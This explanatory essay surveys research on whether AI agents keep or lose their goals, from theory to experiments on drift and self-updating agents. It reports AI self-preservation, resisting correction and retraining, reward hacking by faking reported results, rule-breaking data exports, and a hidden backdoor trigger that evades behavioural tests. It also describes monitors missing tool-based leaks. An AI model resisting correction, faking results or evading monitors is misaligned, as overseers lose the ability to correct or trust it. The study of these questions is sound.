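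| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Expects future moves from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have then | its present or its altered self | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | its present function | its altered self | 5 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command to switch to a utility function that is always at its maximum. Everitt and colleagues proved that this is an optimal policy for any agent of this kind. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its rewards and may be hard to stop.

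The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal, but it doesn't realise that the command will affect how it plays. It is therefore indifferent to it, and could ruin itself by accident. An agent has to predict how its altered self would behave, as well as use its current utility function.

The realistic agent does both, and it does not change its goal. To prove this, suppose the agent chose a successor that would do worse, by the original utility function, after some observation the agent considers possible. That choice would have a lower expected utility than staying the same. But the agent always takes the best option available, so it cannot have made that choice. The successor therefore also chooses optimally by the original function, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it chooses next.

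An agent that protects its goals may still change itself in other ways. It may rewrite its code to run faster, or alter what it would do in situations it will never reach. Its utility function also doesn't need a penalty for self-modification, which helps, because a penalty that spared useful changes would be difficult to write.

The theorem has limits that matter for value drift. It assumes that the agent knows exactly which of its actions would modify it, and how. It covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not those a developer makes. It also protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it, so the realistic chess player might still hack the chess program to report victories that never happened.

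Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent will protect a bad utility function as firmly as a good one, and will resist designers who try to correct it. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent may prefer to stop learning, because any revision looks like a loss by its present function. A realistic agent therefore blocks improvements as well as value drift, unless its goal already gives weight to reflection.

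These theorems concern agents with a particular structure. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what we can predict about a rational agent whose desires are selected at random. He found a bias towards preserving desires, which supports Omohundro, although a bias is weaker than the drive Omohundro attributed to nearly every system.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

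Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, choosing your ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument can rely only on means-rationality, because he wants it to apply to agents with any goal. They say an agent violates means-rationality only when it fails to take the required means to a goal it has.

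Suppose an agent gives up its goal on Monday and does nothing to pursue it on Tuesday. On Monday it has not yet failed at anything, and by Tuesday it no longer has the goal. So it never fails to pursue a goal it holds.

A critic in an online discussion of the paper adapted one of its examples to show what is wrong with this. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at the moment she decides not to, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing to do something she knows is necessary to get one. An agent is means-irrational when it fails to take the necessary means to its goal, even if it will have stopped caring by the time the goal goes unmet.

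This reply appears in the paper as the delay objection. According to the paper, it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something you will need later, but not when that thing is the goal itself, because by the time you fail you no longer have the goal. Southan added in the discussion that an agent could look ahead using its present goal, foresee losing that goal, and conclude that any failures after the loss are irrelevant.

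The critic's argument seems stronger. Marian wants the wall to be blue even if she later stops wanting it. Someone could instead want a blue wall only for as long as the desire lasts, and Southan is right that rationality doesn't rule this out. But most of the goals that people would give to a powerful agent, such as curing a disease, are about what happens in the world, whether or not the agent still cares about it.

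Another participant doubted whether anyone knows how to build an agent that is indifferent to losing its goals. An agent designed to score each moment by whatever goal it has at that moment becomes something like the hedonistic chess player and rushes to adopt a goal that is easy to satisfy. Southan replied that he was not describing hedonistic agents or predicting that any agent will modify itself. He claimed only that an agent that modified itself would not be making a mistake.

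The disagreement is therefore smaller than the paper's thesis suggests. Southan agrees that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He also finds it plausible that developers will build AI systems with self-protecting preferences, but says this would follow from how people build AI, not from rationality alone. That distinction matters for predicting the behaviour of a completely alien mind, but much less for value drift among agents that people design, where the question is how those particular agents will behave. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that recent philosophical critiques of Omohundro's thesis do not remove the safety concern but change what the evidence has to show.

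### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants to keep its goal may still fail to, and the risk is especially high when it replaces itself with a more intelligent successor. The agent cannot predict everything the successor will do, since if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that it is surprisingly difficult for an agent that insists on proof to establish that its successor will serve its goal. A parent agent might act only when a formal system of mathematics, *T*, proves that the action will serve its goal, and might consider a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The parent would like to reason that the successor will act only when *T* proves that the action serves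 the goal, that whatever *T* proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore serve the goal.

The problem is the second step, which the parent can use only if *T* proves, for every statement *S*, that if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true. One such statement is "1 = 0". *T* already proves that 1 does not equal 0, so it could then prove that it never proves "1 = 0", which amounts to proving its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

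The logician Martin Löb later proved, more generally, that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*" only when it can already prove *S*. So the parent can approve the successor's conclusions only by proving each of them itself, which is the work it had hoped to hand over.

An agent could safely trust a successor that used a weaker formal system than its own. If *T*₁ consists of *T*₀ plus the assumption that everything *T*₀ proves is true, an agent using *T*₁ can trust a successor that uses *T*₀, but not one that uses *T*₁. Repeating this step builds stronger systems, but a lineage that started with *T*₁₀₀ would drop one level at each replacement and reach *T*₀ after a hundred. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline but considered the underlying problem only partly solved, particularly for agents that reason with probabilities. Everitt and colleagues avoid the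 problem by assuming that their agent can calculate the expected utility of any modification.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. People choose successors based on track records rather than proofs, and an AI agent could do the same. No theorem prevents it from being 99.9% confident in its replacement. But the remaining risk accumulates over a long lineage, just as copying errors do. For a 99% chance of keeping the goal through 1,000 replacements, the risk at each one would have to be about one in 100,000, and it is hard to see how an agent could become that confident from a track record alone.

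### When the terms of a goal no longer fit the world

Peter de Blanc described another difficulty in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent later adopts a better model that lacks those things, its goal may no longer be clear.

An agent's goal can become ambiguous even if nobody tampers with it or persuades the agent to change it. For example, doctors long treated a person whose heart and breathing had stopped for good as dead, and they rarely needed a finer definition. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting such patients as dead. An agent instructed in 1900 to keep patients alive would have had to decide whether these patients were still alive, because its instruction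 didn't specify whether that depended on the heart or the brain.

De Blanc suggested a way to translate a goal from one model of the world to another. The agent matches old states to new ones so that its actions have the most similar effects in both models, then gives each new state the utility of the old state it matches. Suppose a robot values being in the last of four sections of a corridor, and a more detailed map divides each section in two. The last two sections on the new map match the last one on the old map, so both inherit its value.

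Translating a goal into a new model of the world works well when the new model only adds detail. It is less helpful when the old model was mistaken about what exists. An agent that aimed to save souls and then became convinced that there are none might find several translations that fit equally badly and lead to quite different actions. Omohundro's argument doesn't help the agent choose between them, because it relies on the agent judging each option by its present goal, which has become unclear.

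Such crises could also reintroduce variation in values among agents that began as identical copies. If several translations of the original goal are equally faithful, different copies may adopt different ones. Copies whose translation favours rapid growth would then make up a growing share of the population, even though every copy had tried to keep the original goal.

### Goals that are not stored separately

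The chess player's utility function is stored in one place, where the agent can inspect it and leave it unchanged. Human values are not like this, as the Forethought report notes, and AI agents' values may not be either. The report lists hunger, ageing, social pressure and new arguments among the things that change people's goals, and suggests that these changes helped our ancestors. Evolution gave people appetites, ambitions and other rough substitutes for an explicit aim of leaving as many descendants as possible, and the most useful substitutes vary with a person's age and circumstances. Developers who understood how training forms an agent's goals might be able to leave out mechanisms that change those goals.

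An agent may want to preserve its goals and yet be unable to tell which changes threaten them. Suppose it practises negotiation and gets better at it, but also comes to care a little less about honesty. The same experience produced both the skill and the change in values, perhaps by changing the same parts of its mind. The agent judges the future by its present goals, but it cannot foresee how learning will change those goals.

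Omohundro proposes that the agent work out what it values and write this down as an explicit utility function. But if the written version is inaccurate, adopting it changes the agent's goals, perhaps by a lot. The agent has to check the draft using the same tangled values it is trying to describe, and it will leave out anything it hasn't noticed about itself.

### Keeping the original and consulting it

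In the Forethought report's remedy, an institution stores the original system and starts a fresh copy when it faces a difficult or important decision. The copy has had no time to drift, so the remedy does not depend on any single agent staying the same.

The fresh copy has to learn about the case before judging it, and that learning could also influence its values. The report therefore proposes starting many copies, giving them the facts and arguments in different orders, and letting them compare their conclusions. If the conclusions depend on the order, something other than the original goal is affecting them.

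Agents that need long experience to do their jobs would work under supervision. For example, an agent might spend months on a research problem while copies of it that had spent much less time on the problem approved each new design. The supervisors might miss subtle mistakes, but they could stop anything catastrophic.

These working agents would not need to understand a complicated goal perfectly. In the report's preferred design, a central group of fresh copies would interpret the goal, and every other agent would only have to intend to do what that group would want. This intention is easier to verify than a whole system of values, and an agent that has it will ask when it is unsure.

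The original, or agents it trusts, would also examine any proposed successor. They could put it through simulated crises and give it apparent opportunities to betray the institution. If the successor is more capable than its examiners, the report suggests keeping the gap small and using many examiners with more computing power. These tests provide evidence but not proof, so they don't overcome the Löbian obstacle. They do help limit the accumulation of risk, because later generations can be compared with the stored original and not only with their immediate predecessors. But after many improvements, the original may understand its distant successors too poorly to judge them without help from the generations in between.

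The original also knows nothing about what has happened since it was stored. A brief summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the report says that less-informed copies should object only when they are very sure. They will miss gradual drift if they set that bar too high and block useful learning if they set it too low. When the two sides cannot agree, a sufficiently cautious institution could choose a mediocre but safe option and avoid the subject in future. In the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy or technology. The report acknowledges that these methods suppress changes that come from reflection as well as changes that everyone would regard as corruption.

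The original system must have the right goal, because reloading a flawed system brings back the flaw. According to the report, this would require solving only a relatively easy version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The systems would need to be only about as capable as humans, with values close enough to the intended ones. They also would not have to match unaligned systems in cost or performance, because a dominant institution could prevent anyone from using those.

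That last concession assumes somebody has already ended the competition, so agents for whom premise 4 still holds cannot rely on it. They would have to spend resources on all the supervision and testing, while their rivals might not.

The remedy also requires a lot from interpretability, the study of what AI systems compute internally. Behavioural tests cannot catch a disloyal system that waits for a signal the testers cannot produce. For instance, the system might behave well until it sees the two prime factors of some enormous number. The testers might be unable to find those factors, but the system could recognise them with a single multiplication. The testers would have to find such a plan in the system's internal workings.

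The report estimates how long this might take using an admittedly invented rate, at which a human-level AI needs 50 days to understand 50,000 of a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would take 100 million days of work, or 100 days for a million copies working at once. A rich institution might afford that, but it would be a lot to spend on every new version. Understanding each small part of a mind also may not reveal what the whole is trying to do.

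### Does survival require goals to change?

Some people have a more basic reason to doubt that stable goals are possible, which is that conditions keep changing and whatever cannot adapt dies out. If survival demands constant adaptation, an agent that refuses to change its values will eventually lose to agents that change theirs.

The usual reply is that only instrumental goals need to adapt. An agent whose terminal goal is to protect a forest may spend one decade fighting loggers in court and the next preventing fires. It may also have to learn chemistry, raise money and replace all its hardware. None of this requires it to care about anything other than the forest. Its concern for the forest gives it a reason to adapt everything else, since it cannot protect the trees if it ceases to exist.

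The Forethought report adds that people often have to change their values to change their behaviour, but that AI systems may not need to. A monarchy may need its subjects to hold a religion that justifies the king's rule, because otherwise their egalitarian instincts would make them object. An AI system that shared the monarchy's goal would have no such instincts to overcome.

This answers the simple form of the objection, but not the case where the terminal goal itself conflicts with survival. The report describes a hypothetical institution that wants to stay in power, obey a certain population, and not interfere much with what that population believes. If a new technology leads the population to want a different institution, the existing one has to give up one of these three goals. It cannot solve the problem by changing its methods, because restraint in its methods is one of the things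 it values.

How often this happens depends on the goal. An agent that wants as many books as possible to exist in a million years can use almost any method to get there, while one that wants to run a particular library, in its present building and under its present rules, has far fewer options. Many human values are more like the second goal, because people care about how things happen as well as how they turn out. The goals easiest to keep as circumstances change may therefore be those that place the fewest limits on the means.

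Goals may also become stable in the long run even if rationality doesn't require it. A lineage of agents that don't protect their goals will keep changing until one change happens to produce an agent that does, and then the changes will largely stop. Suppose that in each generation an unprotected lineage has a 1% chance of changing its goals, and that one change in a hundred produces a goal that the agent protects. If all lineages grow at the same rate, half of them will have settled on a protected goal after about 6,900 generations. But each will have settled on whatever goal it happened to have at that point, which may be nothing like what its makers intended.

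## How stable the goals of present AI models are

Omohundro's argument is about agents that understand their own goals well enough to protect them. Most AI agents today are language models (programs that learn to continue text) connected to tools such as a code editor or a trading account. Their goals come partly from training, which leaves them with lasting tendencies, such as a reluctance to help with crimes, that are not located in any single part of the model. Developers can also write a goal into the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before anything else. Most experiments on goal stability use prompted goals because the experimenters then know exactly what the goal is.

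The experiments also differ in the kind of change they can detect. Some follow an agent through a single run while its parameters stay fixed. Others compare an agent before and after it updates itself, or follow a trait through repeated selection. A change that ends with the run does not count as value drift, because value drift has to last.

### Pressure during a single run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. Each simulated quarter, the model read the latest prices and traded. It also received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of rivals' success, which favoured the goal it had not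 been given but contained no order to switch.

The drift score compares a model's run under pressure with an undisturbed one. If the undisturbed model puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal, and puts in 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. The two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit. Adding a few sentences saying that this was the model's only goal removed nearly all of the drift, so some of it may have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human fund manager who kept getting complaints about pollution might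 also conclude that her employers wanted her to take it into account.

In a harder test, the model had to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions later, then notice that it had reached a target and switch back. This tested, on a small scale, an old worry that an agent may come to want for its own sake something it first wanted as a means. Most models became worse at switching back as the first phase grew longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Sonnet's purchases matched the original goal in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the hardest conditions, though, it did not sell quite all of the polluting stocks it had bought earlier.

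Models seem to drift because they tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour their context contains, rather than because the instruction is far back in it. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the model but replaced its own replies with gibberish, drift grew with the number of gibberish replies. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

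### Inheriting another model's drift

If a model continues the pattern in its record, it might also continue a pattern that another model began. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using the same trading simulation with GPT-4o mini and seven newer models or variants, with ten runs per condition. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

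The team then gave each model the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted away from profit, and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. When the transcript came from a long goal-switching run, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time.

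Many of the models that failed had worked out the right goal. In the goal-switching case, they put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. This looks more like neglecting the old holdings than adopting a new goal. In the pressure test, a prompt that explicitly covered existing holdings solved the problem for GPT-5 mini but made little difference to most of the other models.

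How much drift a model inherits also depends on the task. In a second simulation, models ordered an emergency room's queue under instructions to put insured patients first, while administrators' messages and patients' deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered completely after reading GPT-4o mini's transcript, but this task is simpler, and the team ran it only five times per condition.

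Exact copying does not prevent agents from inheriting goal drift. Two identical copies of Qwen3-235B can pursue different goals because one of them took over a task from another agent that had drifted from its goal, and comparing their parameters with the original's would not detect the difference.

Another of the team's tests changed the system prompt after 15 steps, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. On the surface this is the opposite of drift, though a commercial developer would call it a failure. It probably comes from the same tendency to continue a pattern, which can hold a goal in place or pull a model away from it, depending on what the record contains.

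These runs are still short, so a model that held firm for 30 steps might still fail in a longer one. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of agents that work over long periods, describes a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. *The Horizon Gap* also describes how goals can drift through context compaction, in which a system compresses the earlier part of a long record to save space.

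### When instructions conflict with trained values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, set prompted goals against trained ones. They gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming tasks, with ten runs per condition. The system prompt contained a rule that favoured one side of a trade-off between utility and privacy, convenience and security, or efficiency and security. For example, one rule required the agent to write passwords directly into the source code to make testing easier, and its counterpart forbade this. In half the conditions, comments in the code contained arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a warning from outside auditors. A simple program checked whether the agent's code broke the rule.

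GPT-5 mini obeyed a rule to leave users' records unanonymised when the code contained no arguments against it, but broke the rule almost every time when comments in the code contained such arguments. Given a rule that put speed ahead of security checks, it broke the rule more often under pressure as the tasks went on, and in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, and towards security over convenience. But both models hardly ever broke a rule that favoured privacy or security, even when the comments contained arguments against it.

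Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. It was told to anonymise users' records, but it gave way to complaints in comments that anonymised data had made predictions less accurate, and it openly described exporting the full records in its messages to the user. In some models, pressure can therefore override even a value that seems obvious to train for.

Saebo and colleagues count all of these violations as goal drift, but the deeper values of GPT-5 mini and Haiku seem to have stayed stable. An employee who agrees to publish customers' records, then refuses after reading a legal warning, has probably not changed her values. If the same is true of these models, the experiment is evidence that training can instil values that outlast an instruction, at least for three safety-related trade-offs in small codebases. Anyone able to add comments to the code could also exploit such values by inventing a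 security problem to turn the agent against its legitimate instructions.

It is often unclear whether an agent has abandoned its goal or sensibly adapted to new information. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no agreed criterion for telling the two apart. The trading and coding experiments avoid this problem by using binary choices, but choices in real jobs are rarely binary.

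### Agents that update themselves

Some agents carry lessons from one task to the next by retraining themselves, storing memories, writing new tools or reorganising how they work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared agents before and after such updates and found that many had become less safe without anyone intending it, which the researchers call misevolution.

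The largest change came from memory. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its context and its parameters unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

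An AI agent's behaviour can change suddenly. Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer-service agent every ten rounds, and its behaviour stayed steady until a collapse at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds earn good ratings.

Retraining had a more gradual effect. A model trained to solve programming problems it had invented itself became less safe over 200 training steps. Shao and colleagues report that this kind of decline occurs even when the training data contain nothing harmful. A short course of safety training afterwards reversed only a little of the decline.

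In another case, an automated search changed only the procedure around a fixed model. In the winning procedure, the model wrote three answers and a final step picked among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the final step favored more detailed answers, which do more harm when the request is harmful. This is selection on a very small scale, among the drafts of a single agent.

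Refusal rates measure safety behaviour, and an agent can stop refusing without acquiring new goals. The coding agent may simply have become more focused on solving the problem. But a change in memory persists from task to task, so it meets one requirement of value drift that bad behaviour in a single simulated trading session does not.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) later made a more careful comparison between agents that had updated and agents that had not. It introduced 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The early tasks encouraged the agent to become more efficient or thorough, and it could save what it learned as operating rules, memory procedures or tools. The later tasks tested whether it applied those lessons where they did not belong, for instance by giving an employer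 medical details that had been relevant to a doctor's appointment. An identical agent that could not update took the same tests. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which agents that had updated themselves would fail on safety and agents that had not would pass. In the final set of tests, the updated agents failed in 316 of 720 cases (43.9%) and the others in none, but because of this selection, these figures don't estimate how often updates go wrong. Across all the task versions the search produced, the updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (about 32%) and the others in 833 (about 24%). Even this gap may be larger than in ordinary use, because tasks were repeatedly revised during the search to widen it. In 242 cases, only the agent that had not updated failed.

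The same updates helped the agents complete more tasks: 47.2% of the final set, against 35.7% for agents without updates. A developer who measured only completed tasks would therefore keep the updates, including any change they had made to how the agent judges what is private. Average performance can also improve while a few lines of development suffer severe losses of ability, as *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes in self-updating agents.

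None of this establishes how common such drift is. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on 683 papers, concludes that existing work shows harmful lessons spreading from one task to another, but does not show how often agents drift when no attacker is involved. It proposes an experiment in which an agent learns from a stream of ordinary successes, failures and corrections while researchers repeat a fixed set of safety tests and record which updates the agent considered and rejected. Finding no change in the agent's behaviour would also count as evidence.

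### Selection among a model's own answers

In a small project in 2026, one researcher applied selection to a trait directly and tried to forecast the result. The project used two models, with about four and seven billion parameters. Training first gave them a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to describe their own coding habits as insecure. Each round then had four steps:

1. The model writes six answers to each prompt.
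2. A judge compares each answer with an alternative and keeps the two it likes best.
3. The model trains on the answers that the judge kept.
4. A separate set of prompts measures how strongly the model now shows the trait.

The forecast uses only two numbers, the standard deviation of the trait among the six answers and the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. Their product is the expected difference in the trait between the answers the judge keeps and the average answer. For example, if half the answers choose the risky gamble, the standard deviation is 0.5, and if the judge's preferences have a correlation of 0.4 with risk-taking, the product is 0.2. About 70% of the kept answers should then be risky, up from 50%, and after training the model should choose the risky gamble about 70% of the time.

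This is the selection term of Price's equation in another form. The covariance between a trait and fitness is their correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of each, and the rule of keeping two answers out of six fixes the standard deviation of fitness. The top two of six draws from a bell curve lie on average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to 1 that the forecast works without a further multiplier.

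Spread multiplied by agreement accounted for 80% of the variance in what judges selected over 367 rounds. The researcher could use first-round measurements alone to predict the trait's final level, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. Most of the change came in the early rounds.

The judge can change a trait without evaluating it directly. If it favors confident answers, and risky answers tend to sound confident, the model will come to take more risks. But even a strongly biased judge can't shift the model if the answers are all alike. In one run, the model had stopped changing because its answers had become too similar, and adding answers from the original model allowed selection to change it again. In another, replacing the judge with one that always chose the safest answer reversed a rise in risk-taking. Each intervention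 was tested in a single experiment.

The forecasts fail mainly when agreement changes during a run. Training changes the answers the judge sees, which can change what the judge's preferences correlate with. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, some rose and others fell.

Although selection drives these changes, no agent displaces another. One model's values change from round to round, so this is change within a lineage.

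### Selection among simulated models

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models without using any language models. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which measures how good it looks to an evaluator, and a true value, which measures how good its effects are. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm, although nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

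In each generation, the models take a test whose questions activate some of their beliefs, and a model's score *F* is the average signal of the activated beliefs. The program then picks parents for the next generation with probability proportional to e^(*βF*), where *β* sets the strength of selection. True value does not affect this choice. If *β* is 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher is about 4.5 times as likely to become a parent. Children copy their parent's beliefs exactly or, when Eicher allows mutation, swap some of them for random ones.

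In the simplest version, the starting share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/2*π*, where *ρ* is the correlation between signal and true value. That is 25% if the two are unrelated and about 10% if *ρ* is 0.8. With exact copying and no correlation, the share rose to an average of about 35% over 50 runs, because the test removes beliefs that look bad and half of those that look good are harmful. With perfect correlation, no beliefs were deceptive. The strength of selection had little effect on where populations ended up, since with exact copying it can only choose among the original models.

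Mutation gave selection new variants to act on. In a version where beliefs came in beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters, average test scores at the highest selection strength rose from 0.698 to 0.962. Eicher argues that even small random changes between generations let selection support deceptive beliefs, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on test scores. With mutation, stronger selection lowered the average true value from −0.058 to −0.083, which is only slightly below the range of −0.048 to −0.080 seen without mutation.

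Eicher also tried several remedies. Making evaluators steadily better at recognising true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell, which would put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals did not do the same. On its own, rewriting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant loss in test scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But mutation may well have helped, because even good evaluators can only select good beliefs that are already present.

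### What this means for agents that guard their goals

Hardly any of these experiments gave an agent the means to protect its goals. The trading models had no stored copy of their original goals. The self-updating agents saved lessons to do their tasks better, and usually nobody asked them to check what else those lessons might change. The simulated models had no way to resist change. A high rate of drift in such tests therefore doesn't show that an agent determined to preserve its goals would fail.

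Some models seem motivated to preserve their goals. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Ryan Greenblatt and others found that language models sometimes act, without being told to, to keep retraining from changing their values.

Even crude protection helped in several cases. An emphatic prompt kept the trading models pursuing their original goal. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. They also put seven leading models in situations where past records showed a harmful shortcut being rewarded, such as merely reassuring a patient who had been shot. Several models took such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases, but none did so without the records. This supports the Forethought report's proposal to consult a fresh copy of the model before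 important decisions.

An agent may become less reliable at guarding its goals as it learns. Das and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5 before and after updates. The updates made it less likely to notice that a claim lacked support (11.2% of cases, down from 24.6%) and more likely to override a safety boundary (39.2%, up from 20.8%). An outside monitor that read this reasoning caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the fault lay in the agent's operating rules or memory. It caught only 55% when the fault lay in a tool, because the agent's reasoning could be harmless even when the program it then ran leaked data.

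Runs without any drift are encouraging, but too few have been done to show much about a long lineage. If a model shows no drift in ten independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. For Sonnet's 240 runs without a misaligned purchase, that limit is about 1.2%. A lineage of 1,000 replacements would need a risk below one in 100,000, and showing that would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, under conditions at least as hard as the real ones.

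Using small models is a less serious limitation for the work on spread and agreement, because the math of selection is the same at any size. However, a larger model's answers may have a different amount of spread. A model that held a value firmly, and knew that a judge was choosing its training data, could protect the value by never writing an answer that departed from it. The judge would then have no such answers to select, although the developer could still switch to a different model.

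## Inheritance of what an agent has learned

Lamarckian inheritance is the passing on of traits acquired during an individual's life. It is named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who made it part of his theory of evolution in 1809. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arm he developed from years of hammering, but AI models can inherit what earlier models learned, because each round of training starts from the parameters that the last round produced. An agent that wants its values to last can use this kind of inheritance to pass them on, but its successor can inherit its mistakes just as easily.

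### The barrier between body and germ line

Darwin also believed in the inheritance of acquired traits. The German biologist August Weismann gave the main reason for rejecting it, most fully in an 1892 book. In most animals, the germ cells that produce eggs and sperm form a separate line from body cells. Germ cells give rise to body cells, but changes to body cells don't alter the instructions in germ cells. Weismann also cut the tails off mice for five generations, and all 901 of their young grew normal tails. Plants lack this strict separation between germ cells and body cells, and biologists have since found some exceptions in animals, but the rule holds well for most animals.

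Weismann's conclusion threatened Herbert Spencer's hope for moral progress, which relied on people inheriting the habits their parents had acquired. If Weismann was right, social life could train one generation in sympathy, but the next would start with the same inborn feelings and need the same training. Spencer argued against Weismann in print in 1893, the year of Huxley's lecture, and never accepted his conclusion.

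Weismann's barrier keeps the changes an animal's body acquires during life from passing to its offspring. AI models have no such barrier unless somebody builds one. Training changes the parameters that developers copy, so copies inherit what the model learned in training. What an agent learns during a single run usually disappears when the run ends, unless somebody saves it as a memory file or as training data. Resetting agents to a stored original, as the Forethought report proposed, would create a barrier deliberately.

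### Three ideas under one name

Many economists, including Friedrich Hayek and Herbert Simon, have called the evolution of human societies Lamarckian. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, argue that these economists use the word too loosely, because if inheritance meant only that something passes from one individual to another, every flu epidemic would count as Lamarckian.

Hodgson and Knudsen think the term "Lamarckian" makes sense only where a genotype, the instructions an individual passes on, can be distinguished from a phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from those instructions. In Lamarckian inheritance, a change in the phenotype has to alter the genotype, which then passes to the next generation. When people pick up ideas from each other, the instructions themselves may be spreading, which is closer to contagion. In *Agreeing on generalised Darwinism*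 (2011), a later reply to a critic, Hodgson and Knudsen called the label misleading for social evolution rather than strictly wrong.

AI fits their definition best when an agent works out a better method during a run and then trains on its own transcripts, which encodes the new behaviour in its parameters.

People also use "Lamarckian" for variation that someone directs toward a purpose. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) applies the word to evolving computer programs because copying and random mutation are often not the only things driving them. This use of the word concerns where new variants come from and leaves open whether anyone inherits what a parent learned. *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity* (2016) distinguishes directed variation, such as a designer baby, from Lamarckian inheritance, which would occur if a child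 inherited a parent's wound.

A third process, transfer between unrelated lineages, needs neither. Bacteria can copy genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and his co-authors have suggested AI systems might similarly find and take in outside code. All three processes are already common in AI development.

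| Practice | What happens | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | A developer trains an existing model further and copies the result | Inheritance of acquired traits |
| Deliberate redesign | A developer or an agent alters a successor to serve some purpose | Directed variation |
| Distillation | A student model trains on a teacher model's outputs | Inheritance if the student succeeds the teacher, otherwise transfer between lineages |
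| Merging | A developer combines the parameters of several models, often by averaging them | Transfer between lineages, usually closely related ones |
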